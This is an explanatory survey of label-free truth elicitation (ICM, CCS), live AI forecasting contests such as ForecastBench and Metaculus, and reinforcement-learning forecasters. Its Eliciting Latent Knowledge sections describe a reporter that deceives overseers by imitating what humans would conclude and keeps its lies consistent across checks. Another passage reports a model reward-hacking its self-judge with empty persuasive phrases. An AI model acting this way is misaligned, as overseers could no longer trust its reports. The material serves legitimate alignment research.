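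Since nobody can try every labelling of thousands of claims, ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step it chooses the label to which the model gives the highest probability and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, especially early on. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being kept at the first step and less than a 0.1% chance after 2,500 steps. This helps the search recover from a poor start. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

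Wen and colleagues then had Llama models learn from the resulting labels and tested the models on new examples. The table compares the results with those from other sources of labels and with the best CCS result.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
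| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

The reference labels are the benchmark's own answers, except for Alpaca, where they are individual people's judgments. ICM did better than those people, but Alpaca's test answers are the majority opinion of four people. A model could do well on Alpaca by predicting what most people would say, whether or not they are right.

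The blog posts are better evidence that the method can do better than its human supervisors. The correct answers come from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves, and five people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time. ICM used no labels but came close to the result obtained with correct ones. The researchers were suspicious of such results at first, so they repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the data files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They couldn't rule out that Llama had seen some of the benchmarks during pretraining.

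They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic model, which is used to score replies in training, so the comparison depends on that model's scoring. An earlier version of the paper, published by Anthropic, made a stronger claim about a smaller assistant, which won 60% of its comparisons with a human-supervised counterpart.

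### What ICM adds to consistency

The logical rules mainly stop ICM from giving every claim the same label. Without them, ICM did this almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why that works. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers, so maximising coherence means choosing the set of answers that is most likely under the pretrained model. On this account, what the model learned from its training text determines which of the many consistent labellings is chosen. That text contains plenty of truth but also many consistent falsehoods.

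ICM fails when nothing leads the model to favour the intended labelling. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to label the better poem in each pair, and it did no better than guessing. No label-free method could have done much better, since nothing in the task revealed the preference.

ICM's mistakes also have a pattern. Models learned less from a second set of labels that had the same number of mistakes placed at random. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. This helps training, but the remaining errors probably fit that understanding too, so another check of the same kind would likely miss them.

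### When something else is more prominent than truth

The harder case is a task in which the model can recognise the truth but something else stands out more. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets to test this. It uses them to test CCS, other probes and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples and then relabels them over several rounds, reading its own earlier labels each time. It doesn't test ICM itself. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) had compared simple methods of this kind with training on correct labels, and Canavan and colleagues report that the repeated labelling was about as accurate as ICM.

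Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The drop seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

They also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether the statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. This is close to the failure that Farquhar and colleagues had predicted, and it happened without anyone adding an irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the text.

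Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In real monitoring nearly all the examples would be safe, so the researchers trained the methods on data that was 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one; random guessing would score 0.5. No method that relied on this data scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an unrelated and much easier task, scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.

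Finally, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but all the label-free methods had similar confidence in both.

Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Truth may be more prominent in newer models, but this is hard to verify. The researchers could see these failures because they had the answers. Someone using the same methods to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people can't notice would have no answers to compare with, and might not learn of a failure until it caused serious harm.

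### The human simulator

For safety, the most important character a model might imitate is the person checking its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some videos look good only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the system must have information about the tampering, so its developers train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

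They can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, and two different reporters would get all of those right. A *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the system has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Their answers differ only when the evidence would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly. If people mislabel some of the easier cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

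Checks on opposites, rewordings and consequences don't separate the two either. A person who believes that the diamond is in the vault also believes that nobody has stolen it and that it is not in the thief's bag. Real people contradict themselves, but a model could simulate a careful person who doesn't.

Burns has suggested that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these viewpoints could provide another set of fairly consistent answers.

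### Are lies harder to keep consistent?

Police question suspects separately because a true story is easier to keep consistent than an invented one. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar test for the reporter. Suppose thieves carry out almost the same plan twice, putting a fake picture in front of the camera each time, but in one case the picture later rips and reveals the theft. A human simulator will report tampering only in that case, and a person who compares the two answers may notice that the reporter mentions tampering only when people can see it.

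This could work well against a reporter that treats each case separately. If the tester picks the comparisons at random, the reporter can't predict which other cases its answer has to match, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

But training against such checks could also produce a reporter that passes them without being honest. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some dishonest way to pass. If there weren't, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people normally need other principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. They also think cheating could take little effort, because the effort needed to satisfy human checks depends mostly on how people think, while the effort of honest translation grows with the complexity of the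 AI system's picture of the world. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some check would give honesty a large advantage.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one form such cheating could take. The reporter uses the system's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers about a case can then all agree because they describe the same imaginary world. They could agree even if the questions were asked separately, as long as the system's internal state gave the same seed each time.

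Separate sessions hinder a lying model less than separate rooms hinder suspects. Suspects must agree on a story in advance and remember it. Two sessions with the same model run the same program, so a fixed rule such as "answer as the inspector would expect" can produce matching lies without memory or communication. Separate questioning is more likely to catch a model that invents each lie as it goes along.

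A model may also contradict itself without lying. GPT-OSS-120B gave contradictory answers about stock returns in separate sessions, and a remark about coffee made its answers less consistent, though it had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. A contradiction on a sensitive subject is therefore weak evidence of lying unless the model contradicts itself much less often on neutral questions of similar difficulty.

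### Choosing among consistent answers

Consistency can rule out most sets of answers, but it can't identify the true one among those that remain. ArbitrageForecaster had a related problem, since it made a model's forecasts more consistent but not reliably more accurate. A small number of correct labels is the obvious candidate for identifying the true set.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how much a few labels can help. They trained a small model on school maths problems by rewarding it when it judged its own solutions to be correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the real answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed even though the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which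 led it to approve wrong solutions. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because the same phrases worked on most of them. Showing the judge the true answer in 10% of cases kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage.

A larger gap may remain on harder problems. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared models that learned from their own checks with models that also had a final round of training on correct answers. Training on correct answers brought the largest gains on both easy and hard logic puzzles. The gap was wider on open-ended problems, where the models struggled to tell a plausible but flawed solution from a correct one.

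Canavan and colleagues found that combining consistency with labels from an easier task helped only sometimes. A few labels are most useful when they come from the same kind of case as the questions that matter, as they did in the school maths experiment. In the diamond vault, people can label only the cases they understand. The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers in all of those cases, so more labels of that kind would not tell them apart.

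## Live forecasting contests: questions nobody can answer yet

A live forecasting contest scores forecasts against what later happens, rather than against people's labels, as in the diamond vault. Nobody knows next month's inflation rate when contestants submit their forecasts, so a model can't have memorised it, and pleasing a human marker won't improve its score.

ForecastBench is a live forecasting contest for AI systems. It compares them with *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

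### How a ForecastBench round works

Every two weeks, the organisers release 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes by filling in templates from regularly updated data such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The other half, *market questions*, come from four sites where people bet on events or forecast them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its recent average. A market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

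In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a program draws up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when a round includes them. It also records a *freeze value* for each question. For a market question, this is the crowd's forecast on that day. For a dataset question, it is a relevant figure, such as a chess player's current rating. AI developers receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little time to answer them by hand. Forecasts are final after the deadline.

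Contestants submit up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, and one for each market question. Every night, a program collects the latest data and resolves any forecasts that have come due. In the original design, the organisers provisionally scored an unresolved market question against the crowd's latest forecast, since crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the date gets closer. This is a sensible stopgap, but it rewards contestants for agreeing with the crowd until the question resolves.

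In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, the public's had 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122.

Newer models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the organisers now adjust the scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post that analyses the published code and data, explains how this works on the main leaderboard. For market questions, the organisers take the forecaster's squared error and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical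 model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the organisers adopted a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 0%. At the time, the superforecasters had an index of 70.6% and the best AI systems had 67.9%. The index depends on how confident the forecasts are, so 70.6% isn't the share of questions the superforecasters got right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51%.

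The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score because the organisers average the squared errors before taking the square root. But Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their original claim that the index is strictly proper. With a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster's true belief. This incentive weakens quickly as the number of questions grows. In their example with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast to report is already very close to 70%.

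Comparisons of the index across dates are less reliable. Before converting an adjusted score to the index, the organisers add back the average difficulty of the resolved market questions, and that average changes as more questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market price had not changed. The index fell because the market price was less accurate on the newer questions.

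### Level with superforecasters?

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed that the ForecastBench results of the system it introduced were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises ForecastBench, reached the same conclusion about several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

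If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures are between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

The data can't show whether people or machines forecast better, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. The human data are limited because they come from a single round in 2024 and include none of the questions the 2026 systems answered. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

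In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems answer the same questions, about fifty a season, during the same months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer Cup, which was decided on 5 September, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and points went to the contestants who had been closest to the right answer for longest.

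The entrants are not necessarily the world's best human forecasters, and with fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the placings. Before the Cup ended, a forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in Telling the Future that such placings are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

Metaculus ran a separate tournament in early 2026 that gives a more careful comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a group of the best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. When the organisers combined the forecasts within each team, the professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by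 about 20 points. As individuals, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in the 2026 tournament.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks ForecastBench favours machines. Dataset questions come with long historical records and quick feedback, whereas the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes clients who ask about new situations with little data. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, gives an example of a market question that isn't very different from dataset questions, as many aren't: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company also objects that every question is yes-or-no, while most of its clients need probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values.

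Another complaint, which is partly right, is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the teamwork and updating that normally improve their forecasts. They could not revise their forecasts as the months passed, but Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine-day exercise.

The objection about short horizons is harder to answer. ForecastBench includes forecasts for dates up to ten years ahead, but its first round was in July 2024, so the earliest three-year forecasts resolve in July 2027 and the earliest ten-year forecasts in 2034. Any current ranking on dataset questions uses only forecasts for a year ahead or less.

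Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Fed normally schedules only eight decisions a year, and the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

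For these reasons, even if AI systems have caught up on ForecastBench, that result is a poor guide for someone who wants a forecast about a new kind of war or about whether an untested AI system is safe.

### Problems that remain when the answer is unknown

Contestants cannot have memorised an outcome that nobody knows yet, and a resolution rule written in advance prevents a marker from favouring one of them. But whoever applies the rule can still get it wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions mistakenly or controversially. Such errors also change which forecast scores best. If 2% of recorded answers are wrong at random, a forecaster who is certain that an event will happen gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting 98%.

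A contestant can also copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Copying works because the prices are good forecasts. In the organisers' own runs, models had a median index of 68.1% on market questions when they were given the price and 51.5% when they weren't, which is barely better than always saying 50%.

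Dominus calculated that submitting the market price given in the prompt would score 70.9%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With so many entries, a few will appear to beat the market by luck, and after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest to beating it significantly were Cassi's system, at 76.6%, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, at 75.6%.

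Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were copying. Dominus's figures suggest that Cassi's system does more than copy a single price, because even the more recent price from the day forecasts were due would earn only 72.3%. The evidence is moderate. The results for Cassi's system and the superforecasters are statistically significant without the correction, and Dominus argues that leaving it out is fair because others had singled out both before the analysis.

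Correlated questions create a different problem. Suppose a contest has many questions that depend on an election, and each event has an 80% chance of happening if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. If the election is a toss-up, an honest forecaster says 50% for every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that the first party will win says 80% for every question. The gambler can expect 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. The average, 0.34, is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. If several contestants gamble in each direction, one of them will probably come first whichever party wins.

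Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that the top system in a large comparison may rank first because it is overconfident. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, made a similar complaint about Metaculus tournaments that gave prizes to the top few forecasters. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because a prize for first place is not proportional to the score.

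People who are already winning have the opposite incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls leading a football prediction contest in his university's mathematics department with a few games left. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He suggests preventing this by collecting all the forecasts in advance.

The choice of questions can also make results misleading. Polymarket has a large share of questions about cryptocurrency and sport, and Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym. About half of ForecastBench's original question bank came from a single database of armed conflicts. Its organisers reduce this imbalance by drawing equally from each source, but the dataset questions still follow a small number of templates. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success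 on such questions carries over to forecasting in general.

### Pastcasting and its leaks

Developers who can't wait for answers use pastcasting, which tests a model on questions that have already been settled. Unlike a person, the model doesn't remember earlier runs, so developers can ask it the same questions with different instructions and see immediately which version does better.

Later information can leak in, as the audit of Google's date filter showed, and Paleka and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix. Web pages change while their publication dates stay the same. Even an old page can leak information, because the search engine uses present-day knowledge to choose it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Wuhan is a huge city, and the institute became famous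 only after the pandemic began, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that later events affected the ranking.

The way researchers select questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 test because it had resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can infer from the test date that the answer is no. Similarly, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve by 2024 only if the war has started. Paleka and colleagues estimate that this problem affects at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

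Questions written from later news reports are also flawed, because they often include details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judge that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way. They also found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them.

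A model's stated training cutoff may also be wrong. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

Researchers can close some of these gaps by saving copies of the web as it was at the time, leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first question, and using only questions they could have resolved by the time of the test, whatever the answer. Paleka and colleagues argue that readers often can't rule out that leaks inflated a result, but they don't claim to have shown this for any particular result.

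### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with perfectly clean questions, a weaker forecaster can beat a stronger one by luck. To see how much luck matters, suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and we record the difference between their squared errors on each one. Assume these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about right for forecasters who disagree by ten percentage points on uncertain questions. If one says 60% and the other says 70%, the second forecaster's squared error is 0.07 lower when the event happens and 0.13 higher when it doesn't. These two results are 0.20 apart, so for an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation is about half that, or 0.1.

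Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance. An observed gap is significant at the 5% threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a gap of 0.004, a little larger than the difference between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's benchmark, this requires

*n* = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.004)² = 49² ≈ 2,400.

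That isn't enough to detect a real gap of 0.004 reliably. The observed gap will be smaller than the real one about half the time, and then it will miss the threshold. For an 80% chance of reaching it, known as 80% *power*, the real gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.004]² = 70² = 4,900.

The table shows the smallest real gap that a contest could detect with 80% power, under the same assumptions.

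| Independent questions | Smallest detectable gap in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 (about one Metaculus Cup) | 0.040 |
| 99 (Metaculus's professionals against bots) | 0.028 |
| 500 (one ForecastBench round) | 0.013 |
| 1,430 (FutureSearch's comparison) | 0.007 |
| 4,900 | 0.004 |

Metaculus uses other scores and includes questions with numerical answers, so its two rows give only a rough idea of scale. Still, a gap of 0.040 is larger than the 2024 gap between the superforecasters and the best model. The fourth row helps explain why accuracy separated only 22 of FutureSearch's 36 pairs of agents.

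Real contests usually need more questions than this because the questions aren't independent. ForecastBench includes forecasts about the same data series for several dates, and a single financial crisis could settle dozens of questions in the same direction. If questions come in groups of ten and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, each group provides only as much information as about 2.7 independent questions. The contest would then need about 18,000 questions instead of 4,900.

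The calculation also assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered separate sets, so chance differences between those sets also affect the comparison.

### What one outcome can show

Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%, and one did. Their squared error was 0.72, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. But a single upset doesn't show that the 15% forecast was wrong, and MacKay points out that nobody ever learns the true probability.

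*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score she should expect if her own probabilities are right. For a 15% forecast, the expected squared error is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. The actual error on a single question is 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 0.72 if it does, so the comparison is useful only over many questions.

We can measure how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another by dividing the probability the first gave it by the probability the second gave it. The bot's victory favours a forecast of 50% over one of 15% by a factor of 50/15, or about 3.3, which is some evidence for the higher forecast, but not much. When two forecasts are closer, a single outcome provides almost no evidence. If one forecaster says 80% and another says 70%, an event that happens favours the first by a factor of only 8/7. If they gave these same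 forecasts for a long series of events, and 80% was the correct probability for each, it would typically take about 116 events before the evidence favoured the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

A single outcome can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. If someone gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, that outcome favours a rival who said 50% by a factor of fifty. When an extreme forecast turns out right, the evidence for the forecaster is much weaker. Good Judgment praises its superforecasters for holding at 100% on a rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, but if the market was at 92%, that outcome favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

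## Training models on what later happened

Developers can also train a forecaster on outcomes, without writing an answer key, by rewarding forecasts that turn out to be accurate. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, but training can use thousands of them.

### From old news to a reward

In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, by scoring its forecasts against what later happened. Waiting for new events would have taken too long, so they used pastcasting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened using only earlier information. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and used it to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and recorded whether each event had happened.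 It never saw the forecasts, so Qwen couldn't get a better score by sounding persuasive.

Qwen answered each of 5,120 training questions four times, each time reading articles from before the cutoff, reasoning in writing and stating a probability. The reward for each attempt was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), subtracts the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward. It then makes the model more likely to write the text of attempts that scored above the average and less likely to write the text of those that scored below it.

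Suppose the four attempts end in forecasts of 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event's true chance is 60%. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.55 | +0.54 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.43 | −0.72 | −0.03 |

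The correct forecast scores best on average, but on any single question another forecast scores better. The overconfident 80% scores highest if the event happens, and the 30% scores highest if it doesn't. The model can learn the right probability only from many similar questions.

Turtel and colleagues tested the result on 293 Metaculus questions and 500 generated ones, with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events actually happened.

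| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and 19% on the generated questions. It also halved the calibration error on the Metaculus questions. The trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but the larger model had no forecasting training, so this doesn't show that small models would forecast better if both were trained. The baseline was also weak, since the untrained model's score of 0.247 is hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

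The authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose platform generates this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the questions and the trained model.

### Questions with free-text answers

Even a bad argument has a good chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using questions whose answers are mostly names and places. One of its questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025.

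A language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. Another model checked that the article settled the answer, chose the best question from each article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. Before the rewriting, more than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

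The forecaster gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is right. A grading model decides whether the answer means the same as the one in the article, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". When the researchers checked the grading by hand, they agreed with it in over 95% of cases. The reward is

1 + [1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the answer is right,

−*q*² if it is wrong.

The first 1 is a bonus for accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Chandak and colleagues found that they needed both parts. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always claiming zero confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a plain right-or-wrong reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike.

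With the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence, because an unlikely guess scores barely more than giving up. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, stating 10% confidence scores 0.19 when right and -0.01 when wrong. The average is 0.01, compared with zero for giving up. The bonus raises that average to 0.11, and with it "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Since the bonus doesn't depend on *q*, the model still scores best on average by reporting its true confidence.

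The resulting eight-billion-parameter model was tested on 302 questions from news outlets not used in training. It answered 33% correctly and had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Chandak and colleagues tested it only on events from May 2025 or later, because Qwen3 came out in April 2025 without an official date for the end of its training data. Some of the test events in *Future-as-Label* are earlier than that, so Qwen's training data may have covered a few of them. Qwen's poor score before the forecasting training suggests that this didn't help it much.

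### Changing only the reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of scoring rule matters, given that every strictly proper rule favours honest forecasts. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B with five proper rules, using the same 7,076 training questions and settings each time, and tested each version on 965 other questions.

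| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length of output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

The models have similar Brier scores, but the one trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much as the one trained with the spherical rule, and its calibration had hardly improved.

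The scoring rules penalize the same dishonesty by different amounts. If one forecaster believes 50% but says 46%, and another believes 5% but says 1%, both are off by four points, and both lose 0.0016 on average under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the first loses about 0.003 and the second about 0.041, roughly 13 times as much. With unlimited training, both rules might produce the same honest forecaster, but in 200 training steps a model mostly corrects the errors that its scoring rule penalizes most.

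The researchers also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts: less *bias* (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more *information* (forecasts that respond to things that bear on the outcome) and less *noise* (random variation). Reduced bias accounted for more than half of the improvement under every rule. Only about 28% of the events in the data happened, and the trained models gave more low probabilities than the untrained one, so they probably learned in part that most things people ask about don't happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that outcome rewards can encourage models to rely on such base rates. The trained models learned more than the base rate, since answering 28.5% to every test question would have scored 0.204.

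Training with the Brier score added more information, and training with the logarithmic score removed more noise. This difference held up when the researchers repeated both runs with three random seeds. The ranking by accuracy reversed, and the model trained on the logarithmic score had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The study covers one base model and one set of news questions, and only these two rules had repeat runs, so it is weak evidence for preferring any particular rule.

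### Good marks for bad reasons

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much the randomness of outcomes interferes with learning. The experiment used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for getting close to the right answer, and it reached about 75% accuracy. For another, Levy treated each answer as a probability, so that 60 meant a 60% chance of "yes", and rewarded the model according to a "yes" or "no" drawn at random with that probability. This model averaged about 65%, slightly below the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Levy's models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up answering 50% to every question.

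In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that a flaw in the training weakens these results. The original form of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and later work found that leaving out the division improves calibration. For the four forecasts in the table above, the division would make the overconfident 80% forecast gain on average instead of losing. Turtel's and Chandak's teams both left it out, and their models did learn from outcomes.

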